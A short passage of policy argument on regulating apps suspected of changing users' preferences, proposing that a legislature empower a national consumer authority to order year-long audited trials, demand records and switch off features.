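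None of these powers clearly lets an authority order a year-long trial on the suspicion that an app is changing what people want. A legislature would have to create that power and could sensibly give it to a national consumer authority, since such authorities already deal with unfair design in products of every size. The authority would need the right to choose the auditor, demand the company's records and order the company to turn the features off if the app failed.
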